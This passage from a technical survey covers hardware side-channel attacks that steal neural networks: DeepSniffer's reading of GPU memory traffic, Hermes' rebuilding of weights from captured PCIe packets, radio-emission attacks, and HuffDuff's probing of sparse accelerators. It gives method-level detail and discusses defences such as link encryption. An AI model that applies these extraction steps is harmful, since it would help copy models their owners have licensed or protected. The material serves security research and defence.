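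| Position in ResNet-18 | Estimated values | Real map |
|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 803,008 | 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 |
| First group of blocks | 200,968 | 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 |
| Second group | 100,616 | 28 × 28 × 128 = 100,352 |
| Third group | 50,368 | 14 × 14 × 256 = 50,176 |
| Fourth group | 25,280 | 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 |

Each estimate is too high by either 192 or 264 values, which is an error of about 0.02% for the largest map and under 1% for the smallest. Across the networks they tested, Hu and colleagues report up to 98% accuracy for most types of layer. Accuracy was lower for fully connected layers because they usually come at the end, where the maps are small enough to stay in the cache. For these layers, DeepSniffer uses the layer's own reads instead of those of a neighboring ReLU.

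The exact size of a feature map doesn't determine its shape, as was also true on the accelerator. ResNet-18's first convolution outputs 802,816 values, which form a 112 by 112 map with 64 channels but could also form a 224 by 224 map with 16. Hu and colleagues assume that maps are square and that every stride is one, and then try different filter widths. The first convolution actually has a stride of two, so with enough padding to preserve the width, their equations would produce the 224-wide map instead. Their method also doesn't use the number of weights, which helped the 2018 attack rule out many layers but is hard to read from a GPU's traffic.

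Hu and colleagues weren't trying to recover exact dimensions. For ResNet-18, they picked four sets of dimensions at random from those that fit, and all four differed from the real network's. The copies built from them were still close enough to help create images that fooled the original network.

### How accurate the sequences were

Hu and colleagues calculate the error rate by counting the fewest layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct a predicted sequence, then dividing by the real number of layers. If the prediction omits one layer of a four-layer network, the error rate is 0.25. A very poor prediction can have an error rate above one.

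| Network | Published paper (2020) | Preprint (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.020 | not given |
| VGG-16 | not given | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Inception | not given | 0.117 |
| NASNet-Large | 0.144 | 0.132 |

NASNet had the most errors. A search program designed its blocks, which contain many branches. Hu and colleagues argue that such networks still follow the usual order of layers, but the results suggest that they follow it less closely, or at least that their branches make the order harder to see.

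DeepSniffer's mistakes were often harmless. In ResNet-18, it missed one batch normalization layer and added one ReLU that didn't exist, but neither mistake affected the size estimates.

Knowing the usual order of layers reduced the error rate from 0.18 to 0.065 on simple networks and from 0.5 to 0.104 on the most complex ones. The published paper reports a threefold improvement on average, while the preprint reports a twofold one.

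Addresses helped much less with this step. On random networks that contained concatenations, the error rate was about 0.12 without the dependency distance and 0.10 with it. For simple chains it was 0.06 either way. Addresses matter mainly for finding the connections between layers, but Hu and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for that.

They also tested the effect of inaccurate measurements by adding random noise to the validation data. The preprint gives these error rates:

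| Noise | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.16 |

The published paper reports the same rise from 0.08 to 0.16 but, like the text of the preprint, lists the third noise level as 20%. Even at the highest noise level, the error rate only doubled, probably because the order of layers helps correct unclear readings.

This test covers only one kind of error, in which every kernel appears in the record with slightly wrong numbers. A real probe could also miss some transfers, assign them to the wrong kernel or pick up traffic from another program. Testing with random noise of up to 30% is weak evidence of how well the method would work with those errors.

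### A profiler in place of a probe

According to the preprint, the measurements came from nvprof, an Nvidia tool for finding the slow parts of a program. The tool uses counters inside the GPU to report how long each kernel ran and how much data it moved to and from memory. In the published paper, Hu and colleagues say they used these counters to "emulate bus snooping".

The experiment used an ordinary GPU with its normal software and caches, and the counters measured the traffic that left the caches, as a perfect probe on the memory bus would. The results show that run times and transfer volumes are enough to identify most layers, but not that an attacker could collect those measurements from outside.

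nvprof records which kernel caused each transfer. An outside attacker would have to work this out by recording PCIe and the memory bus at the same time and matching the two recordings. Because the K40 spreads its data over many memory chips, the attacker would also have to tap several sets of address wires, or tap one and assume that the others carry similar traffic.

The published paper says that the counters provided run times and the volumes of reads and writes. Finding the connections and the dependency distance also requires memory addresses, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained them. The preprint says that nvprof supplied all the bus information, including the trace of memory requests, but nvprof mainly reports times and totals. The evidence for recovering connections is therefore weaker than the evidence for identifying layers.

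Hu and colleagues nevertheless consider bus snooping practical and cheap. They cite Andrew Huang's extraction of secrets from the Xbox's wiring and HMTT, a toolkit that records accesses to ordinary memory modules. They also argue that their attack needs less data from a probe than the 2018 attack did, because it uses only addresses and can work with an incomplete trace. These are good reasons to think that snooping on a GPU is possible, but neither example involved recording from graphics memory, which is faster and harder to reach.

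Some attackers may not need a probe, because they can read the counters directly. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who shares a cloud machine with the victim and has no special privileges, but regains access to the profiling functions by installing an older driver. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker has privileged access to the system that contains the GPU. For such attackers, nvprof-style measurements are realistic, although someone with full control of a machine may have easier ways to copy the model.

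### Other software and newer GPUs

The networks used to train DeepSniffer ran on the same GPU, framework and library as its victims. Its LSTM had learned how one combination of PyTorch, cuDNN and the K40 turns layers into kernels, although Hu and colleagues say that the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's software. An attacker facing a different combination would probably have to identify it, obtain the same hardware and retrain the LSTM.

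This is often feasible because companies rely on a few standard frameworks. Hu and colleagues also examined TensorFlow and Caffe2 and found that both schedule kernels in a similar way, but they give no error rates for either. Zhibo Liu and colleagues (2024) note that earlier side-channel attacks, including those that use bus snooping, mainly targeted networks running in popular frameworks.

Compilers can change the sequence of kernels considerably. The compiler TVM, for example, often fuses a convolution with the addition and ReLU that follow it into one kernel, which removes the separate ReLU traffic that DeepSniffer uses to estimate sizes. But standard TVM is also predictable. When Li and colleagues had its automatic tuner optimize a convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials, it produced the same schedule every time. An attacker can therefore train on compiled networks instead.

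That training is harder than it was for DeepSniffer. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024) reports that existing methods have trouble settling on a good solution when trained on networks that TVM has optimized. Its attack first learns which operations TVM tends to fuse, then predicts the layers. It outperformed earlier methods in tests on GPU traces.

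Other researchers have also combined a recurrent network with CTC. Ahmadi and colleagues trained five LSTMs on 5,000 random networks running on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, a newer GPU than the K40, and averaged the LSTMs' predictions. The random networks were fairly small, with four to 12 convolutional layers. The researchers again used a profiler, Nvidia's Nsight Compute, and assumed that the attacker had already recovered every layer's dimensions correctly.

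*NASPY* (2022) extends the approach to networks designed by search programs, on which DeepSniffer performed worst. It covers newer operations such as separable and dilated convolutions. A recurrent network with CTC misidentified 3.2% of operations, compared with 11.3% for a transformer on the same task.

Attackers have a much easier task if they only need to recognize a network from a known list. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) identified the 36 image classifiers supplied with PyTorch with 100% accuracy, using only three measurements from profiles of their GPU activity. This method would work well against a company that uses a standard design, but it can't recover a new design.

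The later work that comes closest to a real outside measurement uses radio signals. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna, normally one meter away, to record emissions from five Nvidia RTX gaming GPUs released between 2020 and 2023. The signal's strength rises and falls with the GPU's memory activity. The attack worked from up to six meters away, and the researchers also tested it through a wall.

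Xiao and colleagues used a profiler too, but only on the attacker's own machine. They trained their program on profiler records of memory activity from 2,300 architectures, which are easy to collect in large numbers. They then refined it with radio recordings from 260 more architectures and tested it on recordings from another 260 not used in training.

The average error rate, calculated the same way as DeepSniffer's, was 0.14. It was 0.079 for variants of VGG and 0.20 for ResNet-101. DeepSniffer's error rate for ResNet-101 was 0.067, but it had much cleaner measurements. The program also estimated settings such as filter sizes with 94.0% accuracy. However, radio signals contain no readable addresses, so they can't directly show which layers connect. The victims also processed at least 64 inputs at a time, which probably made each layer run longer and made it easier to recognize. A camera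 that classifies one picture at a time would give a shorter signal.

These experiments also included transformers, which DeepSniffer did not cover. On variants of BERT, a language model from 2018, the error rate was 0.093, lower than for the ResNets. BERT processes a whole text in one pass, but the models behind chatbots run once for every token they generate. An attacker would therefore see a long series of similar passes and would have to work out where each one begins.

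## Rebuilding whole models from PCIe traffic

DeepSniffer and the 2018 attack on accelerators recover only a model's architecture, so the attacker has to train new weights. In a 2020 preprint, Yuankun Zhu, Yueqiang Cheng and colleagues described Hermes, an attack that also copies the weights. They recorded traffic on the PCIe link between a computer and its GPU, then used it to rebuild three image classifiers with exactly the same accuracy as the originals. *Hermes Attack* appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021.

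The attack worked because the link was unencrypted and carried the weights as ordinary numbers. The hard part was interpreting the recorded traffic, which contained millions of packets in formats Nvidia doesn't document.

In a December 2020 talk on *Hermes Attack*, the researchers gave the example of a company that licenses a face-recognition model to another company for perhaps a million dollars a year. The customer runs the model on its own machines and could copy it to avoid the fee. The seller may protect the host computer with secure boot, disk encryption and restricted administrator rights, but these measures don't protect the data on its way to the GPU.

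### What the host sends

The host must send a GPU both the network's weights and the programs that use them, called kernels, over PCIe. Each kernel arrives as compiled code, which the GPU stores in its own memory. To run a kernel, the host sends a launch command containing the address of the code and a set of arguments. These specify where the kernel will find its input and weights, where it should write its output, and settings such as the filter width and stride. The weights and the image to be classified cross the link unencrypted.

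A framework such as TensorFlow works out on the host which kernels a convolution needs and sends the GPU only those kernels, so the names of the layers don't cross the PCIe link. Someone who reads the traffic gets all the numbers in the model but no labels for them.

### Contents and patterns

Hermes reads the contents of PCIe traffic, whereas the earlier attacks relied on patterns in the traffic, and Hu and colleagues needed only kernel events and copy sizes from PCIe. A launch command contains the stride as a number, so the attacker doesn't have to solve equations or train candidate models to find it.

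PCIe traffic patterns can also leak information. *Invisible Probe* (Tan, Wan and colleagues, 2021) studied servers in which a GPU and a network card share a PCIe switch. When the GPU moves a lot of data, requests to the network card take slightly longer. An attacker on another machine can send requests to that card, measure the delays and use a trained classifier to infer which model the GPU is training.

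This attacker never touches the server, and encryption wouldn't remove the delays, because they depend on how much data crosses the link. But the delays don't contain the model's weights, so at best the attacker learns which model is running. The Hermes attacker needs physical access and readable data, but gets a working copy of the model.

### Learning the GPU's programs in advance

In the offline phase of Hermes, the attacker studies known models to build a database. In the online phase, the attacker records the victim's PCIe traffic and uses the database to supply the missing labels.

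Zhu and colleagues first had to recognize the two kinds of command that matter, those that move data and those that launch kernels. To do this, they moved chosen data back and forth, launched kernels with prepared arguments, and searched the recorded packets for matching patterns.

They then ran known networks while Nvidia's profiler, nvprof, listed the kernels in the order they ran. They matched this list with the recorded launch commands to learn which compiled code belongs to which type of layer. They also knew each layer's settings, so they could search each kernel's arguments for those values and learn which position holds which setting.

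Hermes works on unfamiliar models because most developers rely on cuDNN, whose compiled code is the same for everyone. The Hermes database has an entry for each of cuDNN's convolution methods.

The database is valid only for the system that produced it. The positions of the settings differed even among the three graphics cards in the experiment, and another framework may run the same layer with different kernels. The attacker therefore has to repeat the offline phase for each combination of hardware and software, but only once. A kernel that a company wrote for its own model would have no match in the database. The attacker would still have the kernel's compiled code but would have to work out what the code does.

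### From packets to a model

In the online phase, the attacker records the link while the victim model classifies a single image. Only 1 to 2% of the recorded packets are useful. When a small digit classifier processed one image on the oldest of the three cards, the attacker recorded 1,077,756 data packets, of which about 20,000 were useful. Much of the rest was for starting up and synchronizing the GPU.

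The packets also arrive out of order. To fetch data, the GPU sends a read request with a tag, and the host replies with one or more packets with the same tag. PCIe allows a reply to overtake the reply to an earlier request, although the packets within each reply stay in order. Zhu and colleagues therefore matched replies to requests by tag and sorted the replies in the order of the requests.

A large block of weights can fill thousands of packets, with unrelated packets mixed in. The packets of one block usually go to consecutive addresses, so a jump in the addresses suggests an unrelated packet. It can also mean that the block continues elsewhere, because a range of memory that looks continuous to a program may be split into several physical pieces. The researchers' software looks a limited distance ahead for a packet that continues the old range. If it finds one, it discards the packets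 in between. Otherwise, it treats the new address as a continuation of the block. It stops when it has collected the number of bytes specified in the command.

The attacker now has an ordered list of commands. The invented example below shows how such a list reveals a two-layer network. The letters A to F stand for addresses in the GPU's memory.

| Step | Command |
|---|---|
| 1 | move data block X from the host to A |
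| 2 | copy A to B |
| 3 | move data block Y from the host to A |
| 4 | copy A to C |
| 5 | launch kernel 1: input at D, weights at B, output to E |
| 6 | launch kernel 2: input at E, weights at C, output to F |

To identify the layers, the attacker looks up the code of kernels 1 and 2 in the database. Kernel 2 reads its input from E, where kernel 1 wrote its output, so the first layer feeds the second. The other attacks found the same read-after-write dependency in memory traces, but here the attacker reads the addresses directly from the launch commands. Zhu and colleagues represent the whole network as a graph with a point for each kernel and a line for each flow of data.

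The attacker then traces the weights backward. Kernel 1 uses the weights at B. Step 2 copied them there from A, and the last block to reach A before that copy was X, so X contains the first layer's weights. The order matters because the GPU reuses addresses. An attacker who used the latest data sent to A would pick Y and assign the same weights to both layers. The researchers found that GPUs often make such internal copies and, with larger networks, often overwrite the original address.

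For very large blocks, the host uses another type of command that doesn't include the amount of data. The attacker can calculate this amount from the settings in the launch command by using the 2018 attack's weight equation in reverse.

### Three models on three graphics cards

Zhu and colleagues tested Hermes on three consumer graphics cards, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. They recorded the traffic with a Teledyne LeCroy Summit T3-16, a commercial protocol analyzer that engineers use to find faults in PCIe devices. The evidence is more direct than for the 2018 attack or DeepSniffer because the researchers put a real probe on ordinary hardware. PCIe is also easier to reach than graphics memory because the card plugs into a slot, and an interposer can be fitted between the card and the slot.

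The victims were three public models that ran in Keras and TensorFlow. One read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The other two, VGG16 and ResNet-20, sorted the small color pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories. The researchers used no information about the victims' layers during the attack.

| | MNIST model | VGG16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8 | 60 | 72 |
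| Weights | 544,522 | 15,001,418 | 274,442 |
| Accuracy of the original | 98.25% | 93.59% | 91.45% |
| Accuracy of every copy | 98.25% | 93.59% | 91.45% |
| Minutes to rebuild, GT 730 | 5 | 17 | 6 |
| Minutes to rebuild, GTX 1080 Ti | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Minutes to rebuild, RTX 2080 Ti | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Each accuracy figure comes from 10,000 test images, so a match to two decimal places means the copy and the original got the same number right. Equal scores alone wouldn't prove the two models give the same answer for every image. But Hermes copies the stored weights instead of estimating them, and the researchers report that the copies had the same weights and settings as the originals.

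Rebuilding time depends mainly on the number of packets, which varies with the card and the model. The rebuilding time doesn't include the offline phase, which took extensive reverse engineering.

The experiments covered three Nvidia cards and three networks made of common layers. In the talk, the researchers said they believed the technique would work on all existing GPUs and AI accelerators, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. The basic approach should work on any device that receives readable programs and weights over an exposed link. It wouldn't work on a phone whose neural processor is on the same chip as the main processor, because there is no PCIe link between them to probe.

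### Why dropout layers are missing

The rebuilt MNIST and VGG16 models lacked the dropout layers of the originals. Dropout randomly sets some of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. It helps prevent overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

A trained network doesn't use dropout when it classifies an image, so the host launches no kernel for it and the recording contains no sign of it. Leaving the dropout layer out of the copy doesn't change the copy's answers.

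The missing layers could matter a little to someone who wanted to train the copy further, because they would have to choose their own dropout settings. They would also need to choose a learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the weights. Like dropout, the learning rate isn't used to run a finished model and never crosses the link.

The copies also differed from the originals in how they specified functions such as ReLU. Some programmers make such a function part of the layer before it, and others make it a separate layer. Hermes always makes it a separate layer, which doesn't change the calculation.

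### Models too large for the recorder

The analyzer in the experiment had 8 GB of memory, 4 GB for each direction of traffic. That was too little for the full-size version of VGG16, which classifies the larger ImageNet pictures. Its weights take up only about 500 MB, but Zhu and colleagues report that PCIe and the GPU add so much other data that the traffic toward the GPU slightly exceeded the buffer.

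The recording therefore needed more than eight times as much space as the model. This ratio would probably be lower for larger models, since part of the traffic depends little on model size. On the two newer cards, the small VGG16 produced only 13 to 17% more packets than the MNIST model, although it has about 28 times as many weights.

A current language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 GB, 280 times as much as the full-size VGG16. Zhu and colleagues suggested using a bigger analyzer, the Summit T34, which they said could have up to 64 GB of memory. Even if only weights crossed the link, that would hold less than half of the model. At one byte per weight, the model would still occupy 70 GB, more than the analyzer could hold.

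The T34 also records too few of the parallel lanes that make up a PCIe link. Graphics cards normally use 16 lanes, but according to Teledyne LeCroy, one T34 records four and has at most 32 GB of memory. Two units together record eight lanes and have up to 64 GB.

Newer analyzers come much closer to what an attacker would need. The figures in this table are from the manufacturers Teledyne LeCroy and SerialTek.

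| Analyzer | PCIe version | Lanes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit T3-16 (used for Hermes) | 3.0 | 16 | 8 GB |
| Two Summit T34 units | 3.0 | 8 | 64 GB |
| Summit M616 | 6.0 | 16 | 64 GB |
| Summit T516 | 5.0 | 16 | 256 GB |
| SerialTek Kodiak | 6.0 | 16 | 288 GB |

The last two have more than 140 GB in total. If they reserve half for each direction, as the T3-16 does, the T516 would have 128 GB for traffic toward the GPU, slightly too little for the weights. The Kodiak would have 144 GB, enough for the weights but with only 4 GB left for everything else. The Kodiak also has up to eight terabytes of storage, but this holds finished recordings and doesn't extend the capture buffer.

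The alternative is to record the model in parts. Zhu and colleagues propose recovering as many of the first layers as fit in the buffer, then running the model again and starting the recording later. The attacker repeats this until the last layer is recovered, then joins the pieces. With 64 GB available for incoming traffic, a 140 GB model would need at least three recordings, and with 32 GB at least five.

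The researchers didn't test this. They note that the attacker would have to start each recording at the right moment, and that recovering layers without the data from the skipped ones remains an open problem. In the invented example, a recording that starts at step 3 would still include the launch command for kernel 1, which gives B as the address of its weights, but it would lack the data and the copy that put it there. The attacker would have to find them in an earlier recording, and the addresses may have changed when the model restarted.

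### Language models on servers

An attacker also has fewer chances to record a language model's weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the host sends the weights to the GPU once, when the service starts, and they then stay in the GPU's memory. In its measurements on an Nvidia L40S, traffic peaked at about 6 GB a second while the weights were loading. At that speed, 140 GB of weights would cross the link in about 23 seconds. An attacker who starts recording after the weights have loaded sees requests and replies but not the weights.

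Recording the traffic in parts would require several restarts. A customer who owns the machine can restart the model as often as necessary, but an employee at a data center would have to wait for each restart or cause it.

Operators often split large models across several GPUs, which makes each recording smaller but means the attacker needs more recordings. If four GPUs each hold a quarter of the 140 GB model, each link carries about 35 GB of weights. The attacker would need four analyzers, or one analyzer and four restarts, and would then have to combine the recordings.

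Launch commands may also be harder to find. Jain and colleagues say that modern language model services use CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels once and then replays it. They argue that an attacker can therefore no longer see the order of the layers in the traffic while the service is running. The GPU still has to receive the sequence during setup, so traffic captured from the start might contain it.

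Jain and colleagues tested a defense against Hermes that shuffles the order in which layers go to the GPU. They logged data transfers in software rather than recording PCIe traffic with hardware, then turned the logs into simulated packets and used these to copy a small network that sorts images into two classes. Shuffling the layers reduced the copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, no better than random guessing.

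This result probably overstates how well shuffling would work against the original attack. Jain and colleagues say Hermes uses packet sizes, order and timing, and assumes that layers arrive in the order they appear in the network. But the original method gets the order from the launch commands and follows addresses to find each layer's weights. In the invented example, the host could send Y before X and the attacker would still match each block to the right kernel. Shuffling would help much more if the launch commands were also hidden. Jain and colleagues tried their version of Hermes only on the small image classifier, although they ran other tests on language models.

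### An open channel

In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) object to treating Hermes as a side-channel attack. In a footnote to their preprint, they call it "essentially an overt channel" that encrypting the traffic can mitigate. In their view, the attacker reads the secret directly from the packets rather than inferring it from an indirect sign such as timing or power consumption.

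This describes Hermes fairly, although some broader definitions of a side channel include it. The distinction also supported their claim that no earlier side-channel attack had recovered detailed weights. DeepSteal uses Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing the cells next to them. Whether a cell changes depends on the data stored beside it, so a program on the same machine can learn some of the bits in the victim's weights. The attacker then trains a substitute model that agrees with those bits. On CIFAR-10, the substitutes for deep residual networks were more than 90% accurate.

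In the later version of their paper, Rakin and colleagues drop the footnote and group Hermes with physical side channels. They object instead that such attacks require physical access, which may be impractical against a cloud service, so they claim only to be the first to steal weights remotely.

The objection about encryption matters more to an owner who sells a model to customers, since those customers have physical access. Encrypting memory doesn't stop the 2018 attack, but encrypting the PCIe packets hides the programs, arguments and weights, all of which Hermes needs. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) also suggests encryption as a defense.

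Zhu and colleagues also list encryption first among the possible defenses, but ordinary GPUs at the time had no circuits for it. Their other suggestions are weaker. The driver could keep changing the format of its commands to make reverse engineering harder. A second program could send misleading commands, but an attacker could separate the two programs because each uses its own channel to the GPU. Running some layers on the host would keep their weights off the link, but would make the model considerably slower.

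Nvidia's newer data-center GPUs can encrypt the link, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, but Jain and colleagues report that most models still run without this protection.

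## Stealing the structure of a pruned network from a sparse accelerator

The 2018 attack on encrypted accelerators works because the number of values a layer moves equals the layer's size. That isn't true on a sparse accelerator, because the chip leaves zeros out of its memory traffic. Many networks contain a lot of zeros because their owners prune them, setting the least important weights to zero to reduce memory use and make the network faster.

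Dingqing Yang, Prashant Nair and Mieszko Lis got around this problem in *HuffDuff* (2023). Their attacker gives the chip specially made pictures and watches how the compressed traffic changes from one picture to the next. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023), which proposes a defense, reports that HuffDuff typically leaves 40 to 70 possible architectures for a pruned image classifier. The attack does not recover the weights.

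### How compression hides the size of a layer

A sparse accelerator stores the nonzero values and a record of where they belong. One format uses a bit mask, which has a 1 for each nonzero value and a 0 for each zero. The row 0, 5, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 7 becomes the mask 01001001 followed by 5, 3 and 7. At one byte per value, the row shrinks from eight bytes to four. Another format, compressed sparse column, stores each nonzero value with its row number, along with the number of nonzero values in each column. According to Shrivastava and Sarangi, the research chip SparTen uses bit masks and Eyeriss uses compressed columns.

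The weights don't change, so the owner can compress them in advance. The chip has to compress feature maps as it produces them, because ReLU turns negative values into zeros and the number of zeros depends on the input image.

In simulations with their own compression method, Shrivastava and Sarangi reduced the memory traffic of pruned networks by a factor of 2.5, and the chip ran 2.5 times as fast. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the classifier VGG16 on test pictures only slightly, from 91.3% to 90%. Designers still rely on compressed formats. *Sparse-on-Dense* (2026), for example, proposes a chip that calculates with the simple circuits of a dense accelerator but keeps the reduced memory traffic of a sparse one.

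AlexNet's second layer shows why the older equations fail on a sparse accelerator. The layer has 614,400 weights, and an attacker who knew this number could narrow the filter width to a few values. If the owner pruned nine-tenths of the weights, the chip would read only 61,440. An attacker who doesn't know what fraction remains must consider every layer with at least 61,440 weights. The output size is just as uncertain. The layer outputs 43,264 values, but the chip writes only the nonzero ones, and their number changes with the picture.

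Run time is no longer a reliable guide either. If 90% of the weights and 90% of the input values are zero, a chip that skips both does only about 1% of the multiplications.

However, encryption doesn't hide the number of nonzero values. The chip has to compress data before encrypting it, because encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses. The size of the encrypted data therefore depends on how many zeros the chip removed. The attacker can also still see where each layer ends.

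### The boundary effect

HuffDuff's test pictures are all zeros except for a single 1, as Shrivastava and Sarangi explain in *NeuroPlug* (2024). The attacker moves the 1 across the picture and uses the volume of writes to estimate how many output values are nonzero at each position of the 1.

A single row of numbers illustrates the method. Suppose a filter three values wide moves along the row one place at a time, with one zero of padding at each end. A 1 in the middle falls under the filter at three positions, so it affects three outputs. A 1 at the end affects only two, because the third output would be outside the map. With a filter five values wide and a padding of two, a 1 in the middle affects five outputs and a 1 at the end affects three.

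More generally, let the filter be 2k + 1 values wide, with k zeros of padding at each end. The number of outputs that a 1 affects is then:

- a + k, if the 1 is at position a from the nearer end and a is no larger than k
- 2k + 1, if the 1 is farther in

The table gives the number of nonzero outputs for four filters, with no ReLU for now.

| Filter | 1 at position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Middle |
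|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wide | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 wide | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 wide | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 wide, second and fourth weights pruned | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If a filter has no zero weights, the count in the middle equals its width. The pruned filter in the last row has a count of three in the middle, like an unpruned filter three values wide, but its count stops changing at the third position instead of the second. That position is k + 1, so it can reveal the filter's width even when many weights are missing.

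Shrivastava and Sarangi repeated this test on rows of 32 values, with filters three, five and seven values wide and different amounts of pruning. The patterns were distinct enough that they could guess the widths reliably. They also tried it on a 10 by 10 picture, where the same effect appears in both directions. An unpruned 3 by 3 filter produces nine nonzero outputs when the 1 is in the middle, six when it is at an edge and four when it is in a corner.

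The rule assumes enough padding to keep the map the same width, as in VGG16. Without padding, the count for a filter three values wide stops changing at the third position, as it does for a padded filter five values wide. An attacker who can't assume the usual padding would have to consider both widths.

### Why the attack needs many pictures

Pruning can also hide the edge. If the outermost weight on one side of a filter is zero, the counts at one end of the row look like those of a narrower filter, and only the other end shows the true width. If the outermost weights on both sides are zero, the attacker can't distinguish the filter from a narrower one.

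ReLU causes the same problem. A 1 multiplied by a negative weight gives a negative output, which ReLU turns into zero, so a negative weight looks like a pruned one. Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each output, and a positive bias can make almost the whole map nonzero even when the picture is nearly empty. The attacker then has to look for changes in the count, not just the count itself.

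The attack is easier because a layer has many filters and the attacker sees their combined output. Suppose a layer has 64 filters, and random pruning leaves 10% of the weights, half of them positive. The chance that the weight at a given position is pruned or negative in all 64 filters is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Real filters have several weights along each edge, so an edge is even less likely to be hidden completely.

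Away from the edges, a convolution with a stride of one treats every position alike, so moving the 1 there doesn't change the count. A change in the count therefore shows an edge effect, but an unchanged count doesn't rule one out, because two positions near the edge may give the same count by coincidence. The attacker can repeat the test with other nonzero values, which may make different outputs negative and reveal a difference that the first test missed.

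When Shrivastava and Sarangi ran HuffDuff on VGG16, they collected 2,048 traces from different inputs, as in the original attack. That is twice the number of pixels in each of the 32 by 32 images that the network classified.

### Reaching the deeper layers

The attacker controls only the picture, so each later layer receives the output of the layers before it. A filter three values wide spreads the 1 over three positions, and a second such filter spreads it over five. The edge also affects positions further into the picture with each layer. The count stops changing at position 2 after the first layer and at position 3 after the second. Each layer adds its own k to this position, so the attacker can find the width of each filter by subtraction.

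In a small version of LeNet, Shrivastava and Sarangi found that the count for the third layer stopped changing at position 7. Three layers with filters five values wide would give this result, since 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7.

If a layer has a stride of two, the counts alternate between two values as the 1 moves one place at a time, even in the middle of the picture. A filter three values wide, for example, would give one nonzero output, then two, then one again. This pattern would let the attacker work out the stride and how much the layer shrinks the map.

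The boundary effect becomes weaker with depth. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi moved a 1 through 64 positions along the top row of a 64 by 64 picture, and the difference between the edge and the middle shrank from layer to layer. Their detailed measurements of the leak cover only the first five layers of VGG16, which they consider the most vulnerable. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, so there is less evidence about how clearly an attacker can read the later ones. An attacker who is unsure about a late layer could assume it repeats an earlier one, as Hua and colleagues did with SqueezeNet.

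### Compression time and the number of channels

The boundary effect gives the width of the filters but not how many there are. A layer with 64 lightly pruned filters can produce as many nonzero outputs as one with 128 heavily pruned filters. HuffDuff distinguishes the two layers by how long the chip takes to compress their outputs.

The chip must add up all the products for an output value before it can determine whether that value is zero, so it keeps the results uncompressed on the chip until they are finished. The compressor then processes every value, including the zeros. If it works at a fixed speed, the time it takes depends on the uncompressed size of the output, not on how many values are zero. The attacker can estimate this time from when the writes reach memory.

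Suppose a compressor handles 16 values per clock cycle. AlexNet's second layer produces 43,264 values, so compression takes 2,704 cycles whether 4,000 or 40,000 of them are nonzero. An attacker who knows the compressor's speed can multiply the 2,704 cycles by 16 to recover the size of the output. If each channel is 13 by 13, dividing by 169 gives 256 channels.

An attacker who doesn't know the compression speed can still compare layers, since an output that takes twice as long to compress has twice as many values. The attacker would still be missing one number, such as the number of channels in the first layer, and each plausible value would give a different candidate network. This could explain a final list of several dozen candidates.

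HuffDuff needs only the time for a layer's whole output, so the lack of fine timing differences that Lee, Ashok and colleagues describe doesn't prevent the attack.

The method works only if compression takes longer than writing the result to memory. Otherwise, the time depends on the number of nonzero values. The nearly empty test pictures help because they usually give the chip little to write.

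Once the attacker knows the filter width and the numbers of channels, they can use the 2018 weight equation to calculate how many weights the layer had originally. Comparing this with the number of weights the chip reads shows how heavily the owner pruned the layer. If the chip read 61,440 weights for AlexNet's second layer, which originally had 614,400, then 10% of the weights would remain.

In one respect, compression gives the attacker more information. A dense accelerator writes every value, including the zeros, so moving a 1 across the picture doesn't change its traffic. The boundary effect that compression exposes depends on the filter's width, so an attacker could in principle use it to distinguish the 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 versions of AlexNet's second layer, which Hua and colleagues couldn't tell apart.

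### How many candidates remain

In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi tested pruned versions of VGG16 and ResNet-18 that classified the small color pictures of CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also used VGG16 and ResNet-18.

| Network | Possible architectures without the attack | After HuffDuff |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | about 10⁹⁸ | typically 40 to 70 |
| ResNet-18 | about 10⁹⁶ | typically 40 to 70 |

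For VGG16's 16 layers with weights, 10⁹⁸ works out to more than a million possibilities per layer. These starting figures are very rough because they depend on which designs count as plausible. *NeuroPlug*, by the same researchers, counts differently and estimates that an attacker facing their second defense would have 10⁷⁰ possibilities for VGG16 and 10¹⁹⁶ for ResNet-18. The number of candidates left after the attack matters more, and training 70 small classifiers is practical.

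Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated an accelerator and its memory, and describe their baseline as similar to the set-up in *HuffDuff*. A simulator counts every transfer exactly, so their results are good evidence that compressed traffic reveals the architecture, but they don't show that someone could collect the measurements from a product.

### Chosen pictures and exact counts

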